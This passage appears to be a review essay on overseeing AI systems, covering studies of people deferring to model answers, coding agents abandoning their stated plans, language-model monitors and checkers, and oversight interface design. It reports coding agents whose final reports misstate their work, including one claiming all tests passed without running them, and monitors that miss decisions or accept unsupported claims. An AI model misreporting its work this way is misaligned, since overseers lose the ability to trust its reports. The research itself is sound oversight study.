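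Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an encouraging result from 2022, when Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than the people or the model did alone. In the reanalysis, people did worse on factual questions when the conversation went beyond one exchange. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise deferred to the model. People using this strategy can do better than they or the model would alone without being able to spot flaws in the model's reasoning, but only while they know things that the model doesn't.

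To remove that advantage, they chose questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. In their first experiment, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions. For each one, they guessed, discussed the question with a version of GPT-3.5 and answered again. The model's answer, which the researchers had recorded beforehand, was right for three of each person's four questions. Accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, but people would have scored 75% by copying the model's recorded answers (p = 0.007).

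In 72 cases, people answered correctly although the model's recorded answer was wrong. Each of the 192 participants had one such question, so they corrected 37.5% of the wrong answers. Their overall accuracy then implies that they overturned about 18% of the right ones. (In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation.)

Let $a$ be the model's accuracy, $r$ the share of its wrong answers that a person corrects, and $w$ the share of its right answers that the person overturns. The person improves on the model only if

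$$(1-a)\,r > a\,w, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad \frac{r}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

At 75% accuracy, $r$ has to be more than three times $w$, but in this experiment it was about twice $w$. At 95% accuracy, it would have to be more than 19 times $w$. A reviewer whose judgment stays the same can therefore improve the results of a weak model and worsen those of a strong one.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were not significantly more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions that the model had got wrong (p < 0.001). The researchers had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. Still, it offers some support for Layton and colleagues' untested idea of showing pilots the best route on each side of a storm.

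The second experiment gave people more time and access to the web. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, for $17.50 a question. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75% of the time, and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of questions from GPT-4 meant to help them find its mistakes. Accuracy was 73% with the list and 74% without it (p = 0.19). Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help, so this was a weak test of guided checking.

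In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This also happened among participants who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. One reason may be that a wrong answer can consist mostly of true statements. For a Lojban sentence about crying at a funeral, GPT-4 explained each phrase of two possible translations before choosing one. Someone who looks up three words in such an answer and finds the explanations correct will trust it more, even if the choice depends on a fourth.

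It is less clear that confirmation bias caused the rise. Websites may also mislead people on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A separate group of ten people who researched the questions without any AI answers also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. This pattern fits the idea that GPT-4's answers pulled everyone towards its own score of 75%, but the group was tiny and not randomly assigned.

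In both experiments, participants also had to give their own estimate before they saw the model's answer. This simplest form of cognitive forcing did not prevent deference. A person whose initial guess is barely better than chance has little reason to disagree with the model. Deciding first may help an academic adviser more than it helped these participants.

### Plans that agents do not follow

Even a person who judges a plan correctly may not get what they approved. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. They compared the agents' stated plans with the logs of what the agents did and with their final reports, after reducing all three to sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. For a plan $P$ and a log $L$, they defined divergence as

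$$1 - \frac{LCS(P, L)}{|P|},$$

where $LCS$ is the length of the longest series of steps that occurs in both in the same order. If an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but never runs the tests, the divergence is one third.

The average was 0.36 across the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, and agents never carried out about 28% of the planned steps. Both figures are rough. A language model extracted the plans, and 33 of 171 sampled steps did not appear in the agent's text, which could make agents seem to follow their plans less closely than they did. But the six types are so broad that an agent could edit the wrong file and still appear to follow its plan.

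Agents often have good reason to depart from a plan, for instance when a file they meant to edit doesn't exist. Developers were no more likely to change or remove an agent's code later if the agent had departed further from its plan (odds ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.74 to 1.35). But even a sound validator's guarantee would cover only the planned steps, not the ones the agent substituted.

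The agent's final report is an unreliable record of these changes. The median session had 59 actions, the median report contained four claims, and reports covered only about one action in eleven on average. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the log (a correlation of 0.55). One agent reported that all tests had passed, although it had searched the test files but never run them.

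The researchers also used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple text matching could not settle. In a sample of 99 claims, the model judged 67% to be supported, compared with 36% for a human coder. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts. But if the human coder was right, the model accepted 37 of the 63 unsupported claims, and an oversight tool that relied on it would have told its user that those 37 were supported.

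### Errors that the planner and checker share

One possible cause of that leniency is that models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, so a checker may miss an error for the same reason that the agent made it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that models can favour output from their own family. They planned to compare another model but did not, so they cannot rule out that their judge was simply bad at reading logs. VeriPlan could have a similar problem, since GPT-4 both drafts the plan and writes the rules. If GPT-4 misreads the restriction on Ben both times, as applying only in the waiting room, the plan and the rule will agree.

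Shared errors also make a checker look better in tests than it is in use. Suppose the checker catches a share $s_0$ of errors that researchers have planted, but misses every error that comes from a misunderstanding it shares with the agent. If such errors make up a share $c$ of the agent's own mistakes, and the checker catches the others at the usual rate, its real coverage is

$$s = (1-c)\,s_0.$$

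With $s_0 = 0.9$ and $c = 0.3$, coverage is 63%. In the earlier example, a person found 80% of errors alone but only 20% of those left after a check, so the check had to catch more than 75% to be worth having. This checker would appear to meet that standard in a test with planted errors but would fail it in practice. To measure $c$, researchers would need to collect mistakes that agents made on their own and give them to checkers from the same model family as the agents and from other families.

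### Alerts about consequential decisions

People can't read every log, so a monitor might direct them to the few decisions that need their judgment. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a benchmark to test whether language models can find such decisions. One part leaves requirements out of the task description, so the monitor has to detect choices that nobody specified. Another changes a program's behavior in ways that its existing tests don't catch, for example by replacing an exact comparison of answers with a looser one. The third uses real coding sessions in which the developer later objected, and gives the monitor only what happened before the objection.

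Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that organizes the monitor's raw material. In a coding session, it groups each request with the actions and responses that followed, and keeps links to the original records. They tested three models on 50 real sessions that contained a decision worth raising and 50 that did not. The table gives the results with the organized material. The last column is illustrative and assumes that one session in ten needs an alert.

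| Monitor | Decisions caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that would be justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 18% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 27% |

With the raw sessions, all three caught fewer decisions and raised more false alarms. The biggest difference was in GLM-5.3's false alarm rate, which rose from 16% to 36%. Luna's high catch rate means little, because it raised an alert in almost every session. GLM-5.3 was more selective, but it missed nearly half of the important decisions, and about three in four of its alerts would be false. Developers might start dismissing such alerts by habit, or assume that no alert means the agent made no important decision.

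Another limit of the real sessions is that Sun and colleagues identified important decisions from developers' objections, so they could not count decisions the developer didn't notice. Those are the omission errors that a monitor most needs to prevent. The two parts with planted changes avoid this problem, but shared errors may be rarer there than in an agent's own work.

They also built the method into Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five research tasks based on documented failures. Codex disclosed all five key problems, such as validation data that had leaked into training, when the review was included and none when it wasn't. Codex was reviewing its own work, so it could recognize these problems when prompted to look. But five selected cases with one run each are only a demonstration, and the researchers did not test whether alerts help human reviewers make better decisions.

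### Automated reviewers that trust other tools

If people defer to checkers, a language model could do the reviewing instead. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether language models also defer to checkers. They asked models to judge whether functions written in C or C++ contained a security flaw, and supplied notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were true. Others wrongly described a missing safety check as present, or an existing one as missing. The models could have disproved the false notes by reading the function.

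Across eleven model configurations, false assurances swayed verdicts more than false alarms did. Liu and Gao recorded this prediction before testing the last seven models. On average, these seven were 11 percentage points more likely to call a flawed function safe when given a false assurance than when given a true note about the same operations. False alarms made them about 6 points less likely to call a repaired function vulnerable, apparently because the alarm led them to look for the safety check and find it.

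Replacing the human reviewer with a language model therefore moves over-reliance on the static-analysis tool from the person to the model. The tool produces a false claim, the model repeats it in its verdict, and a person who trusts the model never sees that the verdict depended on the tool. Liu and Gao did not test people on the same functions, so the automated reviewer might still be better than a human one. But a language model is not distracted by a joystick, as Skitka's students were, or tired by a long shift, so this kind of deference can occur without distraction or fatigue.

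Telling the models in the same prompt to treat the notes with caution did not reliably help. Liu and Gao tested two models with a separate step that verified each note and showed the model which ones the code contradicted. This clearly helped one model. The other improved less, and that gain could be due to chance.

### What an oversight interface should keep or change

Findings about human attention should carry over, because they don't depend on how the checker works. Skitka's students paid less attention to the gauges when an aid seemed to be doing the monitoring, and people who see a green tick from a language model have the same reason to pay less attention to the plan. An interface should therefore name something the checker did not examine, rather than show only the word "passed".

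The effect of an early suggestion should also carry over. The freelancers had GPT-4's answer in front of them while they did their research, just as the pilots on the way to San Antonio had the computer's route in front of them while they interpreted the weather. When a reviewer knows the subject, the interface could withhold the verdict until they have examined the evidence. For a reviewer who doesn't, it is more promising to show arguments for both answers, as in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues.

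The iPass students preferred specific error messages, but those messages were always right by iPass's rules. A language model can describe an error that doesn't exist, so experimenters should test this preference again with some false messages mixed in. Until they do, an interface should link each message to the step or log entry it concerns, and show whether the message came from a formal program or a language model.

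A student can learn that iPass doesn't account for the timetable and check it personally. A checker built from a language model has no such clear limit on what it covers, so it's uncertain whether people can learn what to check themselves. The interface could report how often the checker caught each type of error in tests, including errors that agents had made on their own. The company would have to repeat those tests whenever it changed the model, and researchers would have to run experiments to find out whether people use the figures.

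Approving a plan should also mean something different when an agent may depart from it. The interface could compare the agent's log with the plan and show which steps the agent dropped or added. Most departures may be harmless, and asking for approval at every change would bring back the stream of prompts that people accept without reading. It would be better to ask only when a change affects a condition the person set, such as the rule about leaving Ben alone with Ana.

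For translated rules like VeriPlan's, the interface could show an example of what each rule permits. Few people would notice the extra $F$ in the formula for the dinner party, but most would say no if asked whether dinner on Thursday was acceptable.
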